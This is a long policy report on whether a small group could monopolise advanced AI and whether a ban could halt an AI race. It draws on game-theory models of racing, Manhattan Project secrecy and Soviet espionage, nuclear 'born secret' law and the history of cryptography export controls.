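# Whether a Few Would Keep Advanced AI to Themselves, and Whether a Ban Could Stop the Race to Build It

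## The two questions and where they came from

Two claims about powerful artificial intelligence often appear together. One is that governments or a small group of insiders would keep it secret and use it for themselves. The other is that no law or treaty could stop people from building it, because anyone who held back would lose to someone who did not. Both claims rely on the history of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, as do most of the replies.

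The claim that a few would keep advanced AI to themselves partly conflicts with the claim that a ban could not stop the race to build it. To hold a monopoly on AI, somebody has to keep everyone else out by secrecy, law or force. If they can do that, a ban is not obviously hopeless, since it would need much the same tools. If nothing can stop the technology from spreading, a few insiders will not keep it to themselves for long. Both claims could still be true, because a state might be able to keep AI from its own citizens but not from another state. The argument then depends on how long particular barriers last, and there is a record of that.

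Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. Superintelligence means AI that is substantially better than humans at all or nearly all intellectual tasks. An AI race is a competition in which firms or states speed up AI development because they fear a rival will build advanced AI first. In this report, a monopoly is exclusive control of the most capable AI by a government, a firm or a small group.

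As of December 2026, nobody has announced a superintelligence, and no treaty forbids building one. In June the historian Niall Ferguson described two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the United States and China, and saw little sign of an arms control agreement (Ferguson 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*). In September Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slowing development of the most advanced AI. According to Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the heads of several rival firms soon backed the call.

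"The few" could be a head of government, a security agency, or the executives of whichever firm builds advanced AI first. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) worry about concentrated control even in a democracy that wins the race. They argue that an AI strong enough to give the United States a decisive military advantage over other countries would also give the handful of people running it a decisive advantage over the rest of the United States, making a coup far more likely to succeed. A race increases this danger because the winners would have built the AI quickly, in secret and without asking the public.

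An older version of the worry concerns labour rather than weapons. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, reprinted a passage about a future in which machines do all the work and "a tiny elite" controls the machines, so that everyone else is superfluous. The passage came from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane but saw some merit in his reasoning. Seven years earlier, the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge had relayed a similar remark by the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, that governments might one day decide they no longer need citizens. The argument is about incentives, since rulers have always needed workers and soldiers but might stop needing them. It is not evidence that any government would make that decision.

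### What a ban might forbid

People who argue about "banning AI" often mean different things. A ban on use allows the technology to exist but forbids certain uses, such as letting an AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon. A ban on development, or prohibition, forbids making the technology at all, as the drafted treaty against superintelligence would. Non-proliferation lets those who already have a technology keep it but stops it from spreading to others, so it is a ban for most countries and a monopoly for a few. A slowdown delays development or makes it slower, but forbids nothing permanently.

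These differ a good deal in how hard they are to verify. Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. A state that uses a forbidden weapon usually leaves witnesses, but one that develops it may not. Every prohibition therefore raises the fear of a covert project, in which a state or group secretly develops what is forbidden. The fear is worse when the technology is dual use, with both civilian and military uses, because inspectors then have to tell a forbidden laboratory from a permitted one.

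### The argument over giving up research

Vinge (1993) made the best-known early case that a ban must fail in *Technological Singularity*, a talk at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030, and wrote that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and deeply feared it. He argued that advances in automation give such a large economic and military advantage that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first."

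Vinge made the same argument about how machines are designed. Safety rules strict enough to work would also make a superhuman machine less capable than one without them, he argued, so competition would favour the dangerous version. Both arguments hold only if the competitive advantage outweighs the fear in every case and for everyone. Vinge asserted that it would but gave no example of a ban that had failed this way.

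Bill Joy took the other side in his essay. He was co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, and wrote as someone who might be helping to build the dangerous technology. He was concerned about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, in which he included intelligent machines. Nuclear weapons needed rare materials and closely guarded information, but he thought these newer technologies would need only knowledge, so individuals could cause the kind of destruction that used to take a state, and that their products could copy themselves. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous lines of development and, where necessary, the pursuit of the knowledge behind them.

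Joy cited the American renunciation of biological weapons as a precedent, but acknowledged that compliance would be hard to verify. Verification gets harder, he wrote, as forbidden work becomes harder to distinguish from legitimate work. The distinction had been comparatively easy in 1945, because civilian and military nuclear technology were reasonably separable and radioactivity made tests detectable. The new fields were thoroughly commercial. Policing them would require inspection on an unprecedented scale, in cyberspace as well as in buildings, and companies would resist it to protect their secrets. He also wanted scientists to swear something like a Hippocratic oath and to blow the whistle on colleagues. He called the problem difficult but "not an unsolvable one", though he gave little argument for this.

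The philosopher Max More replied within weeks in *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), published by the Extropy Institute, a think tank for people who want technology to carry humans beyond their present limits. More put the chance of worldwide relinquishment at practically zero. He argued that six billion people would not agree to give up technologies that promised them medicine, wealth and military power, and that states had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though these are terrifying and relatively easy to detect. He thought a partial ban would be worse than none, because responsible people would give up the technology while hateful and authoritarian ones kept developing it. He also thought that enforcing a ban would bring authoritarian control without achieving the ban's purpose. The worry about power in the hands of a few therefore applies to a ban as well,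 since an authority strong enough to stop everyone from doing AI research would itself be a formidable concentration of power. More also held that even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, it might still be wrong because of the diseases it would leave uncured. His other objections do not depend on that value judgment.

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose predictions had alarmed Joy, agreed with him more than the exchange suggests. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) accepted that the dangers were real and said he often found himself defending Joy against people who thought the technologies impossible. They disagreed about how broad a ban should be. Kurzweil thought no one could cancel nanotechnology as if it were a single project, because a general trend towards smaller machines was leading to it and thousands of groups with different aims were working on it. He argued that abandoning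 so wide a field would drive the work underground, beyond ethics or regulation, and leave the least responsible practitioners with "a monopoly on deadly expertise".

He did accept what he called fine-grained relinquishment. One example was a guideline, which Drexler's Foresight Institute had proposed, against building machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. Another was a design that makes a self-copying machine fetch its instructions from a secure central server each time. These are also bans, but they forbid only a specific dangerous object and leave the rest of the field open. More granted that such limits could help among people willing to observe them, but added that the unwilling would refuse these too.

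Ten years later, McGinnis (2010), a law professor at Northwestern University, argued in *Accelerating AI* that a ban on AI would be harder to check than a ban on nuclear weapons. A nuclear weapon depends on few technologies, and building one takes heavy infrastructure and more money than most non-state groups can raise. Strong AI, by contrast, might be reached by many routes, and colleges can afford the research, which "can be done in a garage". Inspectors had not been able to hold back North Korea or Iran, and McGinnis saw little chance that they could do better with AI. He also expected Joy's oath to fail, because many scientists would decline it, governments would not let their scientists honour it, and even sincere scientists could not tell in advance which discovery would matter. If the United States gave up the technology alone, he argued, rogue states would have more reason to pursue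 it. He wanted the government to fund research into safe AI instead, through expert panels like those that award medical grants.

McGinnis's garage example is now dated. He limited his claim to "current levels of technology", which have since changed. Katzke and Futerman, writing fourteen years later, expect that a project to build superintelligence would need the largest data centres, full of recognisable AI chips, and so would be hard to mistake for ordinary civilian work. They admit that this could change if developers learn to train such a system across many scattered sites, or if better algorithms reduce the computing needed. McGinnis's argument, which could rest on observation in 2010, therefore now depends on a forecast about hardware and algorithms.

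The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP) makes a present-day sceptical case that doesn't rely on the garage argument. It objects that arms control works by counting weapons and capping their number, whereas AI is a general capability used throughout an economy, not a class of weapons. Katzke and Futerman concede this for AI at large, where they expect arms control to fail. They make a narrower claim about superintelligence, which does not exist yet. Because no economy depends on it, a ban on developing it would interfere with much less. This is a new form of Kurzweil's question about how broad a ban should be.

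### Why rivals race, in numbers

By the time Carl Shulman wrote *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009), people who called for regulation to buy time for safety were routinely told that competition between jurisdictions would defeat it, often with the spread of nuclear weapons as the example. Shulman asked where that comparison fails. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) found that states would have more to gain from controlling AI than they had from controlling nuclear weapons, because an accident during development could kill everyone and a small lead could turn into total military dominance. They also found that AI would be harder to control, because inspectors would have to watch scientists and computers across whole countries, and a state that cheated successfully might become too strong for anyone to punish.

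Whether the greater gains outweigh the greater difficulty of checking depends on how rivals reason, which a small example can show. The numbers are illustrative; nobody has measured them.

Two rivals each choose to race or to hold back. If both hold back, each gets 0. If only one races, it wins and gets 10, while the other loses and gets −5. If both race, each has an even chance of winning and gets 2.5 on average. But if anyone races, there is also a chance *p* of a catastrophe, in which case both get −100 instead. The average payoff is then 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* for racing alone, 2.5(1 − *p*) − 100*p* for each side if both race, and −5(1 − *p*) − 100*p* for holding back while the other races.

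| Chance of catastrophe | Both hold back | Both race | Racing alone | Holding back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 1.5 | 8.9 | −6.0 |
| 5% | 0 | −2.6 | 4.5 | −9.8 |
| 15% | 0 | −12.9 | −6.5 | −19.3 |

When *p* is below about 2.4%, both sides prefer a race to mutual restraint, so neither has reason to sign a treaty. Between 2.4% and 9.1%, both would gain from restraint, but each would gain more by cheating while the other complied. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and roughly the situation Vinge and McGinnis had in mind. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the usual case for racing in this form before disputing it. Above 9.1%, a side that trusts its rival to hold back does best by holding back too, because even a certain victory is no longer worth the risk.

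Yet if one side races, the other's best reply is still to race, whether the risk is 1% or 15%. A side that stays out still faces the danger its rival creates, and it also loses the race. So above 9.1% there are two stable outcomes, one where both race and a far better one where both stay out. Which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Vinge was right that fear alone need not stop a race, but he missed that enough fear can stop one if each side is confident enough that the other will stay out.

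With these payoffs and a 10% chance of catastrophe, a government should hold back only if it is at least about 87% sure that its rival will too. That threshold falls to about 50% if the chance of catastrophe is 15%, and to one in three if it is 20%. The more dangerous the technology looks, the less trust an agreement needs and the less perfect its inspections have to be. Katzke and Futerman make the same point in general terms against people who assume that verification must be flawless.

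Both sides have to see the danger, though. If one believes *p* is 5% and the other 15%, the first will race regardless, and the second, knowing this, will race too. Shulman and Armstrong had warned that the powers most optimistic about the risk would be most likely to take the lead.

The more firmly people believe that a few would keep advanced AI for themselves, the harder a ban is to sustain, because the prize for winning looks larger. If winning alone is worth 40 instead of 10 because the winner gets a lasting monopoly, cheating on a restrained rival is the better choice until *p* reaches about 29%. According to an analysis in War on the Rocks, a defence and strategy magazine, some nuclear agreements rested on both sides accepting parity, and a race for a lasting monopoly may offer no such basis for restraint.

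The example assumes that two racers are no more dangerous than one, which is open to challenge. If one racer brings a 10% chance of catastrophe and two bring more than about 17%, because each cuts corners to stay ahead, then staying out is the better choice even when a rival races.

### The published models

The best-known model is about cutting corners on safety. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team can trade safety for speed, the fastest team wins, and the winner's safety level sets the odds of disaster. More enmity between teams raises the risk, and in most cases so does adding teams. If two teams hate losing as much as they hate disaster, and dropping all precautions can make up for the widest gap in skill, the chance of disaster is 50% when nobody knows anyone's capability. It rises to 67% when everybody knows everybody's, because close rivals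 take more risks when they can see how close they are.

Katzke and Futerman reject the prisoner's dilemma and call the situation a trust dilemma, the game that applies above 9.1% in the example. They give each state a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. Their argument depends heavily on the premise that any race for superintelligence carries a serious risk of war, loss of control or the end of democracy at home. For someone who puts those risks near zero, the top row of the table applies instead.

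Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, map when each game applies. They assume a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing and vary how bad a catastrophe is, how far ahead the leader is and how much the winner gains. When the rivals are nearly level and fear each other more than they fear disaster, both race. When they fear disaster enough, both stop even if they don't trust each other. The trust dilemma falls between these cases, as does an asymmetric case in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake. Some of the team work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, but the team still judges that the room for a stable moratorium currently looks limited.

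Rivals in these models mostly choose once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh let two firms watch each other and respond by speeding up or pausing at any moment. As in the other models, low risk leads only to racing, high risk rules out perpetual racing, and in between the firms may race or hold back. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, restraint is harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats builds a longer lead before its rival can react.

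This result looks like the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues found because the two models are about different information. In the 2013 model, a team learns how strong its rivals are and can respond only by taking more risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm learns whether its rival has kept going and can then do the same. An inspection that showed only whether a rival had stopped, and not how good its systems were, would provide the helpful information without the harmful kind.

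*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that can stop only once, permanently, and don't know whether their rival would ever stop. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is moderate, stopping immediately and racing to ruin are both possible, and somewhat faster detection can make matters worse because each firm loses little by waiting for the other to stop first. Very fast detection removes this problem. The paper opens with two remarks from January 2026 that fit the model well. Asked whether he would favour a pause if every competitor paused, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said "I think so", and Amodei agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce it.

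There is less laboratory evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind. Early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind contributed to the unsafe choices, which appetite for risk alone did not explain. The risk fell only on the player who took it, so the experiment tests the fear of losing but omits the risk of shared disaster, which gives both sides a reason to stop.

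That fear can also be mistaken. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe how the idea of a race with China has taken hold in Washington, and judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American sprint would give China a reason to start a race that is not yet under way. Finding out is hard because nobody can count AI capability from satellite images, as they can missiles, and two governments looking at the same evidence may disagree about who is ahead.

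## The Manhattan Project and the secrecy laws that followed

The Manhattan Project, an American programme with British and Canadian help, built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. It is the standard example of a government keeping a decisive technology to itself, and people who want a state-run crash programme for AI often borrow its name.

The Manhattan Project was also a race against Germany, which had mostly dropped out. American leaders believed in 1942 that Germany might be ahead. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein, in *The Manhattan Project* (2019), German Army Ordnance considered a large weapons programme early that year and decided against it. It thought a bomb was possible, but would take too long and cost too much for a war that Germany expected to win soon. The American project continued even after its officials became more or less convinced, by late 1944, that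 Germany posed no atomic threat.

### Scientists who censored themselves

Physicists began the secrecy before any government asked for it. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus in December 1938. If each split released enough neutrons to split more nuclei, the result would be a chain reaction and possibly a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, had worried about this possibility since 1933. In February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the French research, suggesting that such results might have to go unpublished.

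In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Weart reconstructed why the attempt failed. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, first answered "Nuts!" but agreed to go along with the majority. Leading British physicists promised support, and the organisers brought in the editor of the *Physical Review*, the main American journal. The French published anyway. As far as they knew, the plan came from two refugees on the fringe of Columbia physics, and they doubted that everyone would stick to it. They also feared losing credit, and with it the money for their nuclear power work. They thought that papers circulated privately in four countries would eventually reach Germany. The French group's doubts about the others ended a pact that most of the relevant laboratories had accepted, and publication continued for about another year.

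Self-censorship took hold in June 1940, when the physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee to review papers on fission before publication. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, sensitive papers went to a short list of researchers, and journals would eventually print them with their original dates so that nobody lost credit for a discovery. The *Physical Review* held such papers back until 1946 (APS News, 2024).

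The most important withheld paper probably reported a measurement showing that graphite could slow neutrons well enough for a reactor to work. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Quist thinks the American result might have changed the German programme significantly. That is possible, but Germany based its 1942 decision on cost and time, and a working reactor might not have reversed it.

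The lack of published research was also a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing work on fission, guessed the reason, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a bomb project.

### Hiding 125,000 workers

The Army took over the American work in the summer of 1942 and soon put General Leslie Groves in charge. The project's main sites were far from large cities. Plants at Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, enriched uranium, raising its share of the rare isotope that can sustain an explosion. Reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium, an artificial element that can be used in a bomb instead of uranium. Scientists at Los Alamos, in New Mexico, designed the bombs.

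Groves relied on compartmentalisation within the sites, under which each worker learned only what the task required. Oak Ridge operators watched dials and turned knobs without knowing that they were separating uranium. Quist traces this rule to the civilian scientists who ran war research in 1940 and wanted to convince the armed forces that academics could keep a secret, though many scientists blamed the military for it. The rule had drawbacks, including a significant delay in at least one case. At Los Alamos, the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, insisted on weekly meetings where senior scientists could talk freely. The Atomic Heritage Foundation describes this exception as contained "inside the fence".

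Wellerstein puts the Manhattan Project's wartime cost at $2 billion and its peak workforce at over 125,000. Turnover was so high that about 500,000 people worked on it at some point, almost 1% of the American civilian labour force. Oak Ridge alone used about 1% of the country's electricity. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) estimates that spending peaked at 0.4% of national output and 1% of the federal budget. A large unexplained item was easier to miss in a wartime budget that also included about $3 billion for the B-29 bomber.

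In June 1943 Byron Price, the director of the Office of Censorship, asked editors to print nothing about "atom smashing, atomic energy, atomic fission", according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Media Censorship*. Most editors complied, but some newspapers printed leaks. According to Wellerstein's blog, Restricted Data, Washington insiders treated the existence of some atomic super-weapon as an open secret shortly before the Army used it. The project's declassified official history counts more than 1,500 investigations into unauthorised disclosures, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014).

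### Who was not told

Congress paid for the bomb mostly without knowing it. The War Department first drew on money for the Army engineers and on a fund called "Expediting Production". When it wanted more in 1944, officials briefed a few congressional leaders. In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* (2024), the *New York Times* reporter Catie Edmondson says that only seven or eight lawmakers knew the purpose of the $800 million they slipped into that year's military budget. Groves later wrote that even then the leadership knew nothing about the project. He seems to have exaggerated, since Senator Elmer Thomas, who attended a briefing, described in a memoir his astonishment at learning about fission and the bomb.

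Other members of Congress could see that something was going on. In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, Under Secretary of War Patterson (1945) reported that they were growing impatient. The project had spent $1.2 billion by then. Congressman Albert Engel, who sat on the subcommittee for military spending, said he would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson told Engel and two colleagues that he did not know what the project was, but that the country's best scientists and companies were behind it. He then recommended showing Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel for the time being.

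As a senator, Harry Truman led a committee on waste in war spending, which began asking about land purchases for Hanford in June 1943. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, asked him to leave the site alone, and he did. Truman became Vice-President in January 1945, but according to OSTI's *Harry Truman*, a US Energy Department history, he did not know that the Manhattan Project existed until Roosevelt died on 12 April. Twelve days later, Stimson wrote to ask for a meeting on "a highly secret matter". At the briefing the next day, Truman complained that he did not like to read papers. The meeting lasted no more than 45 minutes, according to Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility*.

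For almost three years, a very small group, answerable mainly to one president, ran one of the largest industrial projects in the country. Wellerstein thinks the programme might easily have been delayed or never started if more officials had been involved in the decision. For anyone worried about a few people controlling advanced AI, such concentrated control is the strongest part of the precedent, because it happened in a democracy and the elected officials who were supposed to oversee the spending mostly accepted being told to wait.

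### What the spies took

The system hid the project from Congress far better than from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, came to the project with the British delegation. While working in New York, he passed the Soviets information about uranium enrichment. In June 1945, a month before the first test, he gave his courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. That bomb, the harder of the two designs, used shaped explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium evenly from all sides, a method called implosion. In September he added figures on US production of bomb fuel.

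Theodore Hall, an American physicist at Los Alamos, was nineteen when he approached Soviet intelligence on his own initiative in October 1944. Like Fuchs, he described implosion. Neither man knew about the other, so Soviet scientists could check their reports against each other. American codebreakers eventually identified both from Soviet cables. Fuchs confessed in 1950 and went to prison in Britain. Hall was never charged, and the public learned about him only in the 1990s. Both had worked at Los Alamos, where Oppenheimer had loosened the secrecy rules so that the scientists could work out how to build the bomb.

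The government disclosed a good deal itself. On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, it released *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, an official history by the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth. The Smyth Report explained the basic physics, the two fuels, and the methods that had produced them, but left out implosion and much of the chemistry and engineering. Groves wanted an official line between what the project's scientists could and could not discuss. A Soviet publisher printed 30,000 copies of a Russian translation within months. Much of the report's value to another country's scientists lay in learning which approaches had worked. The bombing of Hiroshima had already shown the most important fact, that a bomb could be built.

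The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, closely copied from the American plutonium design, on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. Groves had expected the American monopoly to last up to twenty years, and in the summer of 1949 the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

Spying saved the Soviet bomb project one to three years, by most estimates. David Holloway, who wrote the standard history of the project, thought it could have produced a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence on the American project. The Soviets also needed uranium, which stolen designs could not supply. Soviet teams searching Germany in 1945 found more than 100 tonnes of uranium compounds. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, estimated that this find saved about a year, which is near the low end of the estimates for spying.

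### Born secret

After the war, many of the project's scientists argued that there was no lasting secret to protect and that only international control would prevent an arms race. The United States proposed such control in 1946, while Congress was writing secrecy into law. Senator Brien McMahon's first draft of the bill left basic science free and restricted only the related technical information. Legislators struggled to separate the two, and news of Soviet spying in Canada and the United States made them less willing to try. In April, a Senate committee added what Restricted Data's *Liminal 1946* (2013) calls a "draconian" secrecy clause.

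The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created a category called "restricted data". It covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing their fuel, or using that fuel to generate power, except what the new Atomic Energy Commission chose to release. Anyone who passed on such data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty if a jury recommended it.

An idea that fits the definition of restricted data is secret from the moment someone has it, whereas ordinary government secrets become secret when an official classifies them. Lawyers therefore call restricted data "born secret" or "born classified". The rule applies even to people who don't work for the government. Quist points out that private researchers could come up with restricted data and then lose the right to possess it because they lacked a security clearance.

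In the same statute, Congress made the Commission the sole owner of all bomb fuel in the country and of every plant that could make enough of it for a weapon. Nobody else could build an atomic weapon without the Commission's authorisation. The law therefore banned private citizens and firms from building bombs while giving the government a monopoly. As far as anyone knows, no private American has ever built a bomb, but the law could not stop the Soviet Union from building one.

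The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 barred the Atomic Energy Commission from giving bomb fuel to any foreign government and, for the time being, from exchanging information on industrial uses. It made no exception for Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. Roosevelt and Churchill had secretly agreed in September 1944 to continue full atomic cooperation after the war, but hardly anyone in Congress knew of the agreement. The British government decided in January 1947 to make its own bomb and tested one in October 1952. It hid most of the cost from Parliament. The United States resumed broad cooperation with Britain on weapons in 1958.

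American law had begun to loosen before then. Industry wanted nuclear power, and President Eisenhower wanted to share civilian reactors with friendly countries. A new Act in 1954 kept the born-secret rule but made it easier to declassify information. It also allowed the United States to help other countries build reactors, relying on safeguards to prevent military use. Quist says the United States implicitly accepted the risk that some of these countries would use the reactors to make weapons.

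People outside the government usually complied when the Commission asked. In 1950 *Scientific American* cut several sentences from the physicist Hans Bethe's article on the hydrogen bomb and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s four companies stopped private research on enriching uranium with centrifuges. As late as 2001, the Secretary of Energy ruled that some privately developed information about enriching uranium with lasers was restricted data.

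In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to publish an article in which the activist Howard Morland explained how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had worked this out from public sources and interviews. The government sued, and on 9 March the federal judge Robert Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, temporarily barred publication. He extended the ban later that month, reasoning that a mistake in the magazine's favour "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all" (quoted in Macmillan's *The Evolution of Censorship*). While the appeal was pending, other publications printed much the same information. The government dropped the case in September, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November.

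Quist calls it the only case in which the government has gone to court to stop a private party from releasing restricted data. Because the government dropped the lawsuit, no higher court decided whether the born-secret rule is compatible with freedom of the press. By the time of the lawsuit, the Soviet Union, Britain, China and France all had hydrogen bombs, but the US government was still trying to keep the American public from learning how they worked.

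### Ideas and fuel

Oak Ridge took 63% of the project's money and Hanford 21%. Los Alamos, where the famous physicists worked and where Fuchs and Hall learned about implosion, took about 4%. Most of the money therefore went into making a few dozen kilograms of fuel. Wellerstein says fuel was a key chokepoint in 1945 and has been ever since.

An experiment in the 1960s showed that keeping the bomb's design secret by then gave little protection. The weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, hired young physicists with no background in weapons and asked them to design a bomb from open sources, but not to produce the plutonium for it. By 1967 they had a plutonium implosion design that the laboratory's experts thought credible.

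Stealing an AI model would save a government more work than stealing the bomb's design did. Soviet spies copied the design in 1945, but their government still needed years to build a bomb. Training a frontier model also takes a large and expensive plant, a collection of chips roughly comparable to Oak Ridge. But the finished product is a file of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and a spy who copies it needs only enough computers to run it. The thief would still need the larger collection of chips to train a successor.

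Making bomb fuel also became easier after 1945. The Manhattan Project had tried centrifuges and essentially abandoned them by 1944, but German and Austrian scientists working in the Soviet Union made them practical after the war. A centrifuge plant uses far less electricity than the plants at Oak Ridge did and is easier to hide. Better algorithms could make controls on AI chips less effective in much the same way.

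## Cryptography: discoveries that intelligence agencies tried to keep

A government that wanted to keep the atomic bomb to itself could guard the fuel as well as the design. But a new method in cryptography, the science of codes, is just an idea that fits in a few pages, and a competent programmer can turn it into software. In the early 1970s most of the experts worked for intelligence agencies, chiefly the American National Security Agency (NSA) and Britain's GCHQ, and the agencies wanted to keep the subject to themselves.

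With an ordinary cipher, the sender and recipient need the same secret key, which somebody has to deliver safely beforehand. Public-key cryptography avoids this because each user publishes one key that locks messages and keeps secret another that unlocks them. This works because some calculations are easy to do but very hard to reverse.

In a toy version of RSA, the best-known method, the recipient multiplies the primes 3 and 11 and publishes the product, 33, together with the number 3. To send the number 4, the sender cubes it to get 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The recipient raises 31 to the power of a secret number, 7, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4. Anyone who knows that 33 is 3 × 11 can work out the 7. The primes used in practice are hundreds of digits long, and nobody has published a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover them from their product.

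### Found twice

James Ellis, an engineer at GCHQ, argued in an internal paper in January 1970 that public-key encryption was possible, but he had no mathematical method for making it work. Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician new to the agency, heard about the problem in late 1973 and quickly found what is essentially RSA. Early in 1974 his colleague Malcolm Williamson found a related way for two people to agree on a secret key over a line that others are tapping. GCHQ told the NSA but made little use of the discovery, partly because the computers of the time were too slow.

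Outsiders were already close to the same discoveries, though none of them knew about GCHQ's work. In 1974 Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, devised a clumsy scheme in which an eavesdropper's work grew as the square of the users' work. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published the general idea of public-key cryptography in November 1976, along with the method Williamson had found. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at MIT, found RSA in April 1977.

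GCHQ therefore had the idea to itself for less than five years, and each of the two working methods for about three. It did not reveal that it had made the discoveries first until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. By then RSA was protecting purchases on the web, and only the order of discovery was still secret.

### What the US government delayed

In July 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned the engineers' association IEEE that its members might break arms-export law by discussing cryptography at international meetings. Hellman spoke at the next meeting anyway and, on the advice of Stanford's lawyers, presented his students' papers for them. MIT stopped mailing copies of the RSA paper to the thousands of people who had requested it, then resumed a few months later.

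The government could also put a secrecy order on a patent application and imprison anyone who disclosed the invention. Unlike the "born secret" rule for nuclear weapons, this took effect only when an official acted. In 1978 officials issued such orders to George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, for a cipher device and to a group of Seattle inventors for a voice scrambler. After protests, they lifted Davida's order within about two months and the Seattle group's within about six. From 1981 many researchers voluntarily sent papers to the NSA before publication, but they could ignore its advice.

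Export controls, which the government also applied to AI models in 2026, had more effect. Encryption was on the Munitions List with tanks and missiles, so a company needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad. In 1992 officials agreed to approve mass-market software quickly if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, which allows about a trillion possible keys. Three years later a French researcher, Damien Doligez, used idle workstations to try the possible keys and cracked a message from the export version of the Netscape browser in eight days. The controls mainly left foreign customers without strong encryption, but some American firms also sold the weak version at home to avoid maintaining two. In 2015 researchers found that many web servers still accepted export-grade keys and that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them.

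The same rules failed to contain free encryption software. In June 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that let ordinary people encrypt their email, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal investigators investigated him for about three years for exporting munitions, then closed the case in January 1996 without charges. PGP remained available throughout. MIT Press printed its source code as a book, since the government did not restrict the export of books. The investigation put Zimmermann in legal danger and probably discouraged other programmers.

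In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with a secret NSA cipher. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key and combine the halves when police had legal authority to listen. A year later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could keep the encryption while disabling the part that let police identify the key. Hardly anyone bought the chip. AT&T had been preparing a phone with a conventional cipher but switched to Clipper at the government's request, so Americans who wanted private calls had to wait.

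Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked in 1992 whether he could publish an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence. He sued in 1995, and in 1996 a federal judge ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing scheme unconstitutionally restrained it. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the court withdrew the panel's ruling so that it could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. As with *The Progressive* and the hydrogen bomb, there was no final ruling because the government backed down.

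President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's export rules in November 1996. Companies could export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to add a way for the authorities to recover the keys. The concession was modest, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, showed in 1998 by building a machine for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in less than three days. The government lifted most of the remaining restrictions in January 2000.

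So attempts to hold back ideas lasted months, while limits on commercial products lasted more than twenty years. Software companies were easier to pressure than a professor publishing a paper or a stranger copying a file, because they had foreign sales to lose. Frontier AI comes from a few large companies, which makes it more exposed to such pressure than academic cryptography was.

### The published lattice results

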